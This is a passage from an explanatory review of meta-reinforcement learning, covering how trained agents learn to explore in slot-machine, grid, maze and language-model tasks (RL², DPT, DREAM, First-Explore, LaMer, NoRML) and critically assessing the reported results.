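|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
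| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network slightly outscores the Gittins index in the first two rows. This is consistent with the theory, because the index is the best policy for an endless game with discounting, and Duan and colleagues could only approximate it.

The ten-pull games are poor evidence of exploration, since a greedy player does almost as well as the network. This player starts by crediting every lever with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so it switches to an untried lever when the current one's record falls below one half. In the longest games, which are better evidence, the network collects 36 coins more than the greedy player but 25 fewer than the Gittins index.

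Duan and colleagues investigated the shortfall by training the same kind of network to copy records of play by the Gittins index. This network performed as well as the index, so such a network could store a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

Duan and colleagues also generated small random environments with ten states and five actions. When the agent had ten episodes in each environment, the network averaged 156.2 points, compared with 150.2 for a hand-designed method that adds a bonus for rarely visited states and actions. With 100 episodes, several hand-designed methods did better than the network. Each environment has 140 unknown quantities, too many to estimate in ten episodes, and the researchers suggest that the network did better in the shorter runs because it had learned to explore less and start exploiting sooner.

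In the third experiment, the agent had two episodes to find a target in a maze that it saw only through a simulated camera. In the best training run, successful searches took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched for it again. The shorter second search shows that the agent used what it had learned, but it is weaker evidence about exploration, because finding the target in the first episode earned a reward anyway.

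Wang and colleagues designed a test in which an agent could give up some immediate reward to gain information. The agent had five pulls on a machine with eleven levers. One of the first ten levers paid 5 coins and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the 5-coin lever. A payout of 0.2, for example, meant lever 2. On the first pull, a lever chosen from the first ten paid 1.4 coins on average, while the eleventh paid 0.55.

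The trained agent pulled the eleventh lever once and then the best lever four times, for an average of 20.55 coins. An agent that searches the first ten levers one by one averages 11 coins. Thompson sampling searched this way even with the correct starting beliefs, for the same reason it never pulled the lever with the sign in the earlier example.

This is stronger evidence than passing the equal-payoff test, because the agent gave up 0.85 coins on its first pull to get information. But the informative lever was the eleventh on every training machine, so the agent could have stored the rule "pull lever eleven first" and not had to work out at deployment which lever was informative or whether the information was worth the lost coins.

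In another experiment, training stored a way of adjusting how fast the agent learned, which is more flexible than an opening move. The payout probabilities changed quickly within some blocks and slowly within others, and the agent could tell which kind of block it was in only from its rewards. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to the agent's choices and found that recent rewards counted for more in the fast-changing blocks. The weights were frozen, so the agent made this adjustment through its memory.

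Two details limit what these results show about exploration without encouragement. In the slot-machine experiments, Wang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favoured random choices, and they reduced its weight to zero during training. The finished agent gave up immediate reward to gain information without any bonus, but early in training the algorithm had encouraged it to vary its actions. The agents also needed reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed it, performance fell to chance on every slot machine they tried.

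### Why the stored policy should resemble Bayesian planning

Ortega and colleagues explain why this kind of training should lead to the best possible balance between exploration and exploitation. Let θ stand for the task and P(θ) for the frequency with which training presents it. For a policy π, the average total reward is

J(π) = Σ P(θ) · E[ R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + … | θ, π ]

where the sum runs over all tasks. Nobody can usually compute J exactly, but training can estimate it by sampling tasks, running the policy on them and averaging the totals.

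The policy receives only the history, not θ, so it has to treat all tasks that have produced the same history alike. Suppose 300 of 1,000 machines have a good right lever, which pays nine times in ten, and the rest have a bad one, which pays once in ten. If the agent pulls every right lever once, 270 good levers and 70 bad ones will pay. The agent has to respond to that first payout in the same way on all 340 machines, 79% of which are good.

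Bayes' rule gives the same figure: 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79. Sampling the tasks and grouping them by history had the same effect as applying the rule, so no one had to program it into the agent. The policy that maximises J is therefore the one a Bayesian planner would follow if its starting beliefs were P(θ), the mix of training tasks.

By the same argument, a network choosing between two noisy levers needs to remember only how many times each lever has paid out and failed. Statisticians call these totals a sufficient statistic. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. When they plotted its memory, they found a grid much like the one the theory predicts, with a position for each combination of heads and tails counts.

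All this assumes that training finds the best policy, which they call "a very strong assumption". *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) divides this assumption into two conditions: the network must be able to represent the best policy, and the training algorithm must find it. On Duan and colleagues' hardest slot-machine problems, the network could at least roughly represent the best policy, but training did not find it.

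Ortega and colleagues add that designers may get this kind of learning without planning for it. If a network with limited memory keeps learning to predict a single endless stream of data, its memory must eventually return to an earlier state, although the source of the stream may now be in a different state. Each return acts like the start of a new task. The network can then learn how to learn even though nobody divided its experience into tasks, and designers have little control over what it learns.

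### Checking the theory inside trained agents

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using problems small enough to solve exactly. They used ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two-lever slot machines, each lasting 20 steps. For the slot mach tasks, they trained networks only to maximise discounted reward and compared them with players that used the Gittins index.

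After training, the networks' rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal players. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but ended up with much the same near-optimal behavior. The comparison for slot machines used total reward because several different policies can be equally good. Total reward does not separate policies very well in short games, where even a greedy player can score well, as Duan and colleagues' results show. The networks and the ideal players could therefore have explored somewhat differently and still earned nearly equal reward over 20 pulls.

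Mikulik and colleagues also examined the networks' internal states to test whether each agent could simulate the other. Agent A can simulate agent B if every memory state of B can be translated into a state of A that produces the same output. They gave both agents identical histories and trained a separate network to translate between their states.

Translation from the trained network to the ideal player worked very well, so the ideal player could simulate the network. In the other direction, the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network stores more information than it needs. For example, the ideal predictor is in the same state after the sequence heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because both contain two heads and one tail. The network may be in a different state after each sequence, and a translation cannot map the ideal predictor's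 single state to both.

A good match between memory states is weak evidence by itself, because even untrained networks often had memories that translated well into the ideal player's states. This is probably because a large random network keeps a distinct trace of almost any history. The agreement in outputs is more convincing, since untrained networks don't act like ideal players. Together, the results support the theory for short, simple tasks. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may fail to find it.

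### Learning to explore by imitation

A network can also learn to explore without being trained to maximise reward. For example, Duan and colleagues trained a network to copy the Gittins player by predicting its recorded actions, and the network acquired its exploration from those records.

Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to learning algorithms. The designer runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saves its complete learning histories, from unskilled early episodes to skilled later ones (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*). A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict each action from what came before it. To do this well across a long history, it has to predict how the algorithm improves. On a new task, the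 transformer can improve by continuing that pattern, with its weights fixed.

The transformer's exploration comes from the algorithm it copies. If that algorithm took random actions early on, the transformer learns to vary its early actions too. But nothing in the records trains the transformer to try the right lever if the algorithm never tried it.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee and colleagues also introduced in 2023, learns instead to predict the best action for a task from a history from that task. The history can come from any policy, even a random one, but the designer must know the best action for each training task.

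A network trained only to name the best action explores when it samples actions from its predictions, because those predictions reflect its uncertainty about which action is best. The right lever is the correct answer on 30% of the two-lever machines, so a well-trained DPT with no history gives it a probability of 30%, and an agent that samples from this prediction tries it 30% of the time. This is Thompson sampling, but no one had to write down beliefs to sample from. Ortega and colleagues had already described a similar scheme in 2019, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions.

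The three kinds of training lead to different first moves in the ten-pull game:

| Training | What the network learns to produce | First pull |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward over the block | The action with the highest expected total | Right, always |
| Algorithm Distillation | What the recorded algorithm did next | Whatever the algorithm did |
| DPT | The best lever for this machine, as far as the history reveals it | Right, 30% of the time |

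A perfectly trained DPT would share the weaknesses of Thompson sampling. On Wang and colleagues' machine, it would never pull the eleventh lever, because that lever is never the correct answer. A network trained to copy an algorithm that pulls the eleventh lever could learn to pull it too.

### Do these models really sample from beliefs?

Lee and colleagues proved that DPT carries out posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, if the network is expressive enough and has unlimited training data. Chen and colleagues tested whether this holds for networks that people can actually train. They define a posterior sampler as an agent whose action probabilities have the form

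P(a | h) = Σ K(a | θ) · p(θ | h)

Here p(θ | h) is the agent's belief in hypothesis θ after the history h, and K(a | θ) is the probability that it takes action a after drawing θ. In Thompson sampling, K assigns probability 1 to the best action under θ. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a network could satisfy it without containing anything that looks like a list of beliefs.

The first condition is that only relevant information may affect the action probabilities. On an ordinary slot machine, two histories with the same number of pulls and the same total payout for each lever must lead to the same probabilities. Chen and colleagues changed histories in two ways that preserved these totals. They sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward or, where rewards could take any value, replaced each lever's rewards with their average plus noise that summed to zero.

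The second condition is that an agent must not expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. Suppose a Thompson sampler gives the right lever a 30% probability of paying and then simulates pulling it. In 30% of the simulated cases the lever pays and the probability rises to 100%. In the other 70% it fails and the probability drops to zero, so the average is still 30%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. To test for it, Chen and colleagues had models generate 5,000 continuations of a history and checked whether the average action probabilities changed.

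DPT predicts only actions, so it cannot generate the rewards that the second test requires. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward. GDPT learns from records of Thompson sampling to predict each next action and reward, much as Algorithm Distillation predicts actions. All the models were small transformers, trained on slot machines with five or ten levers and histories of up to 500 pulls.

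DPT and both variants failed the first test in every setting. DPT′ also failed every version of the second, and GDPT failed all but two. Chen and colleagues then redesigned DPT and DPT′ so that the order of a history could not affect the output. This necessarily solved the sorting problem, but the models still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the second test.

Yet some of the models made good decisions even though their action probabilities differed from Thompson sampling's. On machines whose payouts followed a bell curve, GDPT lost almost exactly as much reward as Thompson sampling did. DPT′ also came close to matching Thompson sampling when it chose actions based on histories that another policy had collected.

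The failures are easy to overstate. With 5,000 samples, a statistical test can detect a tiny difference, so the very small p-values that Chen and colleagues report are strong evidence that a difference exists but don't show that it is large. Their altered histories are also unusual, because long runs of pulls in rising order of reward hardly ever occur naturally, and the replacement noise was about twice as spread out as the noise in training. Training stores good answers only for likely histories, so a model could behave much like a Bayesian in ordinary play and still fail on these.

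The second test partly avoids this problem because the model writes the continuations itself, but it may be unfair to DPT′. That model learns the reward of the best action, so whenever it generates a pull of the right lever, it also generates a reward. On the two-lever machine, even a perfect version would choose the right lever 30% of the time and then become certain of it. The other 70% of the time, it would choose the left lever, learn nothing and stay at 30%. Its average probability of choosing the right lever would rise to 51%, so it would fail the test because of what it was trained to predict. GDPT learns the rewards of whichever actions appear in its records, so its failures are better evidence against posterior sampling.

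Stored exploration can work well without being exact Bayesian inference. Mikulik and colleagues found near-optimal play in games of 20 steps. Chen and colleagues found measurable departures from posterior sampling in models trained on much longer games, including models that earned about as much as Thompson sampling. When a Bayesian agent meets an unfamiliar history, its response follows from its starting beliefs and the evidence, but a trained network's response also depends on how its training generalises. Two agents with equal scores on familiar machines may therefore explore differently on a new one.

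## What the earlier training must supply

A network learns a way of exploring only if exploring increased its reward during training. On the two-lever machine, it did so because the agent pulled levers on the same machine ten times in a row, its memory kept the results, the first pull got credit for coins that came later, and the training records included pulls of the right lever. Some of these conditions may be unnecessary, which could be tested by removing one at a time and checking whether the agent still explores.

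Rentschler and Roberts removed three of these conditions in turn, expecting recurring tasks, memory and credit across episodes all to be necessary. Credit across episodes means that training counts rewards from later episodes in favour of actions taken in earlier ones. The agents did badly without recurring tasks or memory, but credit across episodes mattered less. The experiment did not vary the training data, so it provides little evidence about whether those data must already cover the alternatives.

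### The experiment with Llama

Rentschler and Roberts started from Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion weights, and trained a small set of added weights. The model reads a record of recent actions, observations and rewards, and outputs a value for each action the agent could take next. The training method is Q-learning, which moves each value towards

r + γ · (highest value among the next actions)

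where r is the reward that followed the action. The agent simply takes the action with the highest value. No bonus or deliberate randomness enters its choices.

In one environment, the agent plays a slot machine with three levers, each of which pays out with a fixed probability, and an episode is a single pull. In the other, a variant of the game Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a small grid with holes in it and earns a reward of 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. After every episode, the machine or grid changes with probability 1/n, so the agent spends an average of n episodes on each one.

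The scores run from 0, for an agent that acts at random, to 1, for one that already knows the best actions. The table shows how they changed as blocks got shorter.

| Average episodes per block | Three levers, ε-greedy | Three levers, Thompson sampling | Three levers, trained model | Frozen Lake, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
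| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

With long blocks, the trained model beats both hand-designed methods on the slot machine. This is less surprising given that Thompson sampling performs best in much longer games. With one pull per block, the model scores 0.043 with a margin of error of 0.130, which is indistinguishable from chance.

### Tasks that recur

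On the slot machine, the score had to fall to zero whether or not the agent still tried unfamiliar levers, so the fall doesn't show that exploration stopped. If every pull is on a new machine, nothing the agent has seen can help it, and no player can beat random choice. Average reward, Rentschler and Roberts's main measure of exploration, can only detect exploration that increases reward. A more direct test would take the agent trained on one-pull blocks, leave it on one machine for thirty pulls, and record which levers it tries.

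The stronger argument for this condition comes from calculating the value of information. Knowing what the right lever pays is worth 0.15 coins on each remaining pull, so it is worth nothing when no pulls remain. Ending a block with probability 1/n after each pull effectively multiplies the discount factor by 1 − 1/n. Rentschler and Roberts used a discount of 0.9 per episode, so blocks averaging three pulls would give an overall discount of 0.6, and blocks averaging two would give 0.45. The two-lever agent should try the right lever only if the discount exceeds 0.57, so it would explore in the three-pull blocks but not in the two-pull blocks.

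The agent needs a later occasion to use what it learns, which one long episode can provide as well as several short ones. The tasks must also differ from one block to the next. If the same lever won on every training machine, the network would learn which lever it was and have nothing left to find out.

Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where the agent spent its time in one Frozen Lake grid, over ten trials. They describe the early episodes as wide exploration and the later ones as exploitation of the paths it had found. Their percentages fit that description poorly. In the first three episodes, the agent spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the square below it, and it hardly ever reached the goal. From the eighth episode on, that share fell to 73%, which suggests a slow search outwards from the start. In some trials the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped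 exploring, and in others it never found the goal.

### Memory

Memory here is the number of tokens, or small units of text, that the model can read back.

| Tokens of memory | Three levers | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

An agent that forgets each result before its next choice cannot benefit from exploring, so average reward has to collapse here too, whatever the agent tries. The table is more useful for showing how much memory is enough. On the slot machine, the agent still scores 0.547 with 64 tokens of memory, because recording a pull takes only a few tokens. Recording a Frozen Lake episode takes many more, and the score is nearly zero with 256 tokens.

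More memory did not always help. On the slot machine, the model did better with 256 tokens of memory than with 1,024, although the margins of error barely overlap. One possible reason is that every training batch held the same number of tokens, so the model learned from 128 separate stretches of play at a time with the shorter memory, but only 32 with the longer one.

Longer tasks require more memory. *METTA* (2026) presents a meta-reinforcement-learning method with a long-context memory and compares it with earlier designs on long tasks with rare rewards. One earlier design, TrMRL, tended to repeat similar exploration, and another could use only a short record of previous episodes. The new method had a much higher success rate, and its lead reached about 40 percentage points on unfamiliar kinds of robot task. The methods differ in more than memory, so these results are weaker evidence that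 memory matters than results from shrinking a single model's memory.

### Credit across episodes

To see what credit across episodes does, suppose the agent's first pull earns no reward, whichever lever it chooses. It may still try the right lever and see the result. It then has one pull that can earn a reward, in a new episode on the same machine.

If it hasn't looked, it should take the left lever, for 0.5 coins. If it has, it takes the better of the two, which pays on average

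0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

So the look is worth 0.15 coins. If training credits each action only with rewards from its own episode, the look gets a credit of 0, the same as if the agent had learned nothing, and this credit doesn't make looking more likely. If training also counts the next episode's reward, multiplied by 0.6, the look gets an extra credit of 0.09.

A look normally costs 0.2 coins, which the credit for later pulls has to outweigh. This takes two later pulls without discounting and five at a discount of 0.6 per episode. A designer who sets this discount therefore also decides how much exploration training will favour.

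When Rentschler and Roberts set it to zero, the score in Frozen Lake fell from 0.670 to 0.408. They report no appreciable fall on the slot machine, but give no score.

The Frozen Lake result is easier to explain, because an episode there has many steps and training still passed credit between them. An agent that finds the goal is rewarded in the same episode, so it can learn to search without credit from later episodes. That credit would matter for actions that help only in later episodes, such as checking for a shorter route. So it seems reasonable that the agent kept only part of its score.

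### The pseudo-Thompson conjecture

The slot-machine result is harder to explain. Because actions get no credit for rewards in later episodes, the model learns only to estimate each lever's next payout, which should make the agent greedy.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's value estimates behave like random draws. If the estimate for a lever were drawn from the values that are plausible given the record, rather than being their average, then choosing the lever with the highest estimate would amount to Thompson sampling. Networks trained this way normally learn averages, but transformers can produce outputs that look random when their context is long and messy. The researchers think these outputs act as the draws, and they call the result pseudo-Thompson sampling.

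They state the idea too loosely, describing the draw as coming from the distribution of rewards that an action is likely to bring. For a lever that pays one coin or nothing, such a draw is always 1 or 0. If one lever pays nine times in ten and another pays five times in ten, an agent that drew a payout for each and broke ties at random would choose the worse lever 30% of the time, however much experience it had. Thompson sampling settles on the better lever because it draws from beliefs about each lever's average payout, and those beliefs narrow with experience.

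As evidence, Rentschler and Roberts ran many trials on the same machine, each time filling the model's memory with different random play. The model's choices varied a lot between trials at first and became more uniform as the evidence built up. A purely greedy agent could show the same pattern, because different early records favour different levers, while long records tend to agree. Greedy agents can also do well without any randomness, as Duan and colleagues' greedy player, described earlier, did when it nearly matched their trained network in ten-pull games. Rentschler and Roberts compared their model with ε-greedy play, which loses some reward by choosing levers at random, but not with a purely greedy player.

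One could test the conjecture by collecting many records that contain the same wins and losses for each lever but differ in irrelevant details, such as the order of the pulls. A greedy agent that read only the totals would choose the same lever every time. A pseudo-Thompson sampler would choose each lever about as often as that lever is likely to be the best. (Chen and colleagues treated sensitivity to order as a departure from posterior sampling. Here it would be the source of the randomness.)

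As Rentschler and Roberts point out, earlier work shows that randomised value estimates can produce efficient exploration without a bonus, but in that work the designers added the randomness. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that their own mechanism has no theoretical proof and may not carry over to more complex tasks. The Frozen Lake result suggests it carries over only in part.

### Learning to look and learning to use the result

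Credit across episodes may also not be enough. Several groups had this problem when they tried to get agents to explore more, and their fixes show what else training must provide.

The problem first came up with MAML, a method that learns starting weights from which one ordinary learning step on a new task works well. The agent must first act briefly in the new task to collect data for that step. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) noticed that training rewarded what the agent did after the step but gave its earlier actions no credit for producing useful data. They added this credit in a version called E-MAML. According to Amin and colleagues, later analysis confirmed that the original MAML does not learn a good exploration strategy. E-MAML explores better, but it is poor at assigning credit to individual actions.

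Stadie and colleagues also modified Duan and colleagues' RL² to include unrewarded exploration in training. Their version, E-RL², marks some episodes as exploration and sets their rewards to zero when computing weight updates, though the network still receives those rewards as input. Its early actions therefore earn credit only for the later rewards they make possible.

The researchers tested E-RL² on Krazy World, a grid game in which colours, controls and the layout change from one world to the next. An agent has to find out which squares give points, which are slippery and which kill it. After three exploratory episodes, E-RL² had the best final scores of the four methods. Ordinary RL² did comparatively badly. The researchers watched it find one goal square and then stop exploring. RL² does receive credit across episodes, but a goal it has already found gives a reward immediately, while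 a search for others gives one only if it succeeds. In a set of mazes, E-RL² solved many, while RL² solved them only sporadically.

Making the look free removes its cost but doesn't teach the agent to use the result. Suppose that, after an unpaid look, the agent picks the better lever with probability q. Its paid pull then brings in

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5q) + 0.7 × 0.5q = 0.15 + 0.5q

With q = 1 this is 0.65, as before. A beginner that picks at random has q = 0.5 and earns 0.4. An agent that never looks and always takes the left lever earns 0.5, and that habit is easy to learn. Looking earns more only once q exceeds 0.7. Until then, training pushes the agent away from looking, and an agent that stops looking gets no practice at using what a look reveals.

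Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Their method, DREAM, gets round it by giving each training task a label. One policy sees the label and learns how to act on each task without having to explore. On the two-lever machines, it would learn to pull the right lever on those labelled good and the left lever on the rest. A second policy doesn't see the label and learns to find out what it says. Its reward for each step is

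log q(z | record after the step) − log q(z | record before the step) − c

z is the useful part of the label, q(z | record) is the probability that a separate network assigns to z after reading the record, and c is a small penalty for taking time. On a good machine, looking at the right lever raises that probability from 0.3 to 1, which gives a reward of 1.20 before the penalty. On a bad machine, the probability rises from 0.7 to 1, and the reward is 0.36. Pulling the left lever reveals nothing, so it gives no reward. The second policy can therefore learn to look while the first is still incompetent.

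This reward is an exploration bonus. DREAM gives it only during training, when the labels are available, so the finished agent explores new tasks without one. Observing only the finished agent would not reveal that it was trained with a bonus.

DREAM also limits how much information z may carry, so that the agent doesn't learn to look for useless facts. In one test, an agent could ride coloured buses to find out where they went, while some grey buses were never useful. DREAM tried only the useful buses, but without the limit it wasted its exploration on the grey ones. E-RL² did no better than an agent that never explored, even though its exploration episode earned no reward. In a 3D world, the agent had to walk round a barrier and read a sign that said which colour of object to collect. DREAM learned to read the sign. The methods that trained exploration and exploitation together avoided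 all the objects, since collecting the wrong one lost a point, and scored about zero. Liu and colleagues designed most of these tests to need separate exploration, and averaged over only three training runs, but the gaps between the methods are large.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) separates the two skills without using labels. An exploit policy learns to maximize reward in one episode, given a record of earlier exploration. An explore policy learns to produce episodes that improve the exploit policy's results, regardless of the reward earned in those episodes. After training, the researchers try different numbers of exploration episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

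They also ran the clearest demonstration of the trap. The agent has 100 pulls on a slot machine. One lever always pays 0.5, and the others average 0 as a group, though some pay much more. First-Explore collected 127.7 and Thompson sampling 123.3, while RL² averaged 56.1. In four of its five training runs, RL² learned to pull the guaranteed lever every time, for a total of 50. The researchers then reduced the guaranteed payment to 0. Although this change can only lower the available reward, RL² now learned to explore and did well, because exploring no longer meant giving up 0.5 per pull while the agent was still learning how to use the results.

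The same thing happened in larger environments. In dark rooms with hidden rewards and penalties, where exploring increases total reward only after more than three return visits, RL² and a related method, VariBAD, learned to barely move and scored 0.2, while First-Explore scored 2.0. In a 3D maze, both learned to turn on the spot and scored 0. First-Explore scored 0.47, and perfect play would score at most 0.64.

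One drawback of First-Explore is that its explore policy ignores its own reward, so a penalty for dangerous actions has little effect on it. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot cook that tries out harmful mistakes in someone's kitchen.

Agents trained on total reward can avoid the trap. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to pull the informative eleventh lever first. One pull of that lever revealed everything. The extra term that encouraged random choices early in training would also have kept the agent trying the lever while it learned to use the answer.

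### Training data that cover the alternatives

Rentschler and Roberts's agents also avoided the trap, probably because all their training data came from random play. In RL², the policy being trained also collects the data, so once it stops trying a lever, it stops learning about that lever. When a policy is trained on a fixed set of random play, the other levers keep appearing in the data however much it comes to prefer the guaranteed one, so it keeps learning about them.

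Q-learning also helps because it values each pull as if the best-looking action will follow, even if the random player did something else. On the two-lever machine, half of the random records begin with the right lever. From these, the network can learn that the right lever is worth pulling again if it paid, and that the left one is better if it didn't. It can then credit the first pull with the coins that a competent player would go on to collect.

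Rentschler and Roberts did not test what happens without the random play. A simple test would be to train on records from a player that never pulls one of the levers. The model would then have no evidence about that lever's rewards, and credit across episodes could not make up for that lack.

Random data are practical only in small environments, such as three levers or a grid of sixteen squares. In a large maze, a designer would have to cover the alternatives some other way, for example by keeping the policy random for longer or by rewarding coverage during training.

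The paper doesn't make clear whether the random play in the agent's memory at test came from the same machine or grid that the agent was tested on. If it did, the agent began with information it had not chosen to collect, and part of its score reflects how well it used that information rather than how well it explored.

### A language model trained across attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied credit across episodes to Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on games and online shopping tasks. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a new plan. It can read these notes and the record of its earlier moves during the next attempt. Its weights stay fixed during these attempts.

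An action in attempt n gets credit for the rest of that attempt's reward and for later attempts:

G = (reward still to come in attempt n) + 0.6 × (reward of attempt n + 1) + 0.36 × (reward of attempt n + 2)

A success earns 10 points and ends the trial. Measured from the start of the trial, the value of a success falls by 40% with each extra attempt, from 10 points on the first to 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third. Training also gives the reflection credit for the result of the next attempt, so the model learns to write notes that help with that attempt.

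Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats each attempt at a task separately. Both used 24 attempts at each task per training update, but LaMer grouped them into eight trials of three attempts each. The table shows the percentage of tasks that LaMer and the best ordinary method solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
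|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer is ahead by 11.8 percentage points in Sokoban, 19.3 in MineSweeper and 13.9 in Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives rounded figures of 11, 14 and 19, but attaches the last two to the wrong tasks.)

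In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse than the ordinary model on the first attempt and better afterwards, as we would expect of an agent that gives up early reward for information. This trade is worthwhile under LaMer's objective. Ignoring discounting within an attempt, LaMer's MineSweeper results come to 6.0 points per trial, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary model. If only the first attempt counted, LaMer would get 4.4 points and the ordinary model 5.2.

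But LaMer's first attempts may also be weaker because it gets less practice at them. In each update, only eight of its attempts are first attempts, compared with all 24 of the ordinary model's. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt in both games they tried, by 17.6% to 5.9% in Sokoban and 47.7% to 39.1% in MineSweeper.

Some of the gain also comes from memory. The ordinary models in the table couldn't see their earlier attempts. With access to them, they solved 47.9% of Sokoban tasks, 60.4% of MineSweeper and 74.0% of Webshop within three attempts. LaMer's lead shrinks to 8 points in Sokoban and 14 in MineSweeper, and grows slightly in Webshop, to about 15. The ordinary models had never trained with this memory, so the remaining lead reflects both credit across episodes and practice in writing and using notes.

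LaMer's performance also depends on what its memory contains. It did better on all three tasks with only the reflections than with both reflections and full records, reaching 80.5% in MineSweeper. With only the records, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban tasks, fewer than an agent with ordinary training and no memory.

The tasks don't all test exploration equally well. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a fully visible board, and the prompt gives the rules, so an attempt reveals no hidden facts. The gain there probably comes from planning better after a mistake. MineSweeper hides its mines, and Webshop hides product details until the agent opens a page. Even in these tasks, the agent could gain from remembering what it found, such as where a mine was, without having chosen its actions in order to learn. One could test for this by giving LaMer the record of an ordinary model's first attempt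 before its second attempt. If LaMer did as well with that record as with its own, its first attempts would be no more informative than the ordinary model's.

Jiang and colleagues cite the variety of the agent's play as further evidence. LaMer's attempts varied more than the ordinary model's, but the untrained model's attempts varied most, and it solved hardly anything. Variety shows that training preserved some alternative ways of playing, many of which a pretrained model has from the start. It doesn't show that the agent chose them to gain information.

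Of the discounts tested between attempts, 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 worked best in MineSweeper. Giving early attempts more credit for later rewards isn't always better, but it seems to help most where early clicks reveal hidden facts.

What LaMer learned carried over to new tasks. On the hardest boards, with more boxes or mines than in training, it led ordinary training by 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the researchers trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. When it had to find and place two objects, it succeeded 50.2% of the time, compared with 36.0%. Its 23-point lead on the cooling chore was about the same as its lead on cleaning, which it had trained on. The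 new chores differ only modestly from the training chores, since they take place in the same kind of house and use much the same commands. LaMer takes about twice as long to train as the ordinary method because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

The table sets out how far these experiments support each condition, for agents that explore because it brings them more reward.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
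|---|---|---|
| Tasks that recur, or another later use for what the agent learns | Necessary | Information is worthless without a later use. Scores fell to chance with one-episode blocks, though on the slot machine they would have fallen whatever the agent did. |
| Memory | Necessary | An agent cannot use a result it has forgotten. Scores fell to chance when memory was very short, but the longest memory was not always the best. |
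| Credit across episodes | Helpful | Rentschler and Roberts saw little change on three levers without it, but a fall from 0.670 to 0.408 in Frozen Lake. Jiang and colleagues found large gains with it, combined with trained reflection. |
| Training data that cover the alternatives | Merely present | Random play supplied them to Rentschler and Roberts, who did not test training without them. The agents that got stuck in Norman and Clune's experiments suggest that they matter. |

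## Exploring when no reward is observed or no task is given

Most of the agents described so far could see their rewards while they explored. If someone covers the coin tray of the two-lever machine, the table the agent learned in training is of little use. The agent still pulls the right lever first, but it can't tell whether the lever paid, so it doesn't know which row to use next. To do better, it needs some other sign of what the pull achieved.

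### A learned stand-in for reward

Suppose every machine has the same good motor and the same bad one, but on some machines the wires to the levers are crossed. An agent that can see which motor turns will know after one pull which lever to use, even with the tray covered. *NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) addresses problems of this kind. For example, a robot might learn to walk where a tracking system measures how far it gets, and later have to cope with a drifting sensor or a faulty motor where there is no tracking system. Only its body or surroundings change, not its goal.

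NoRML extends MAML, the method that learns starting weights from which one learning step works well. In simplified form, MAML's step is

θ′ = θ + α · Σ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of starting weights, α is the step size, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A is the advantage, which is how much more reward followed the action than expected. The step makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but computing the advantage requires rewards.

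NoRML replaces A(s, a) with the output of a second network, A(s, a, s′), which takes the state, the action and the next state as input. It also adds the same offset to the weights for every task, so that the agent can act differently before and after the weight update.

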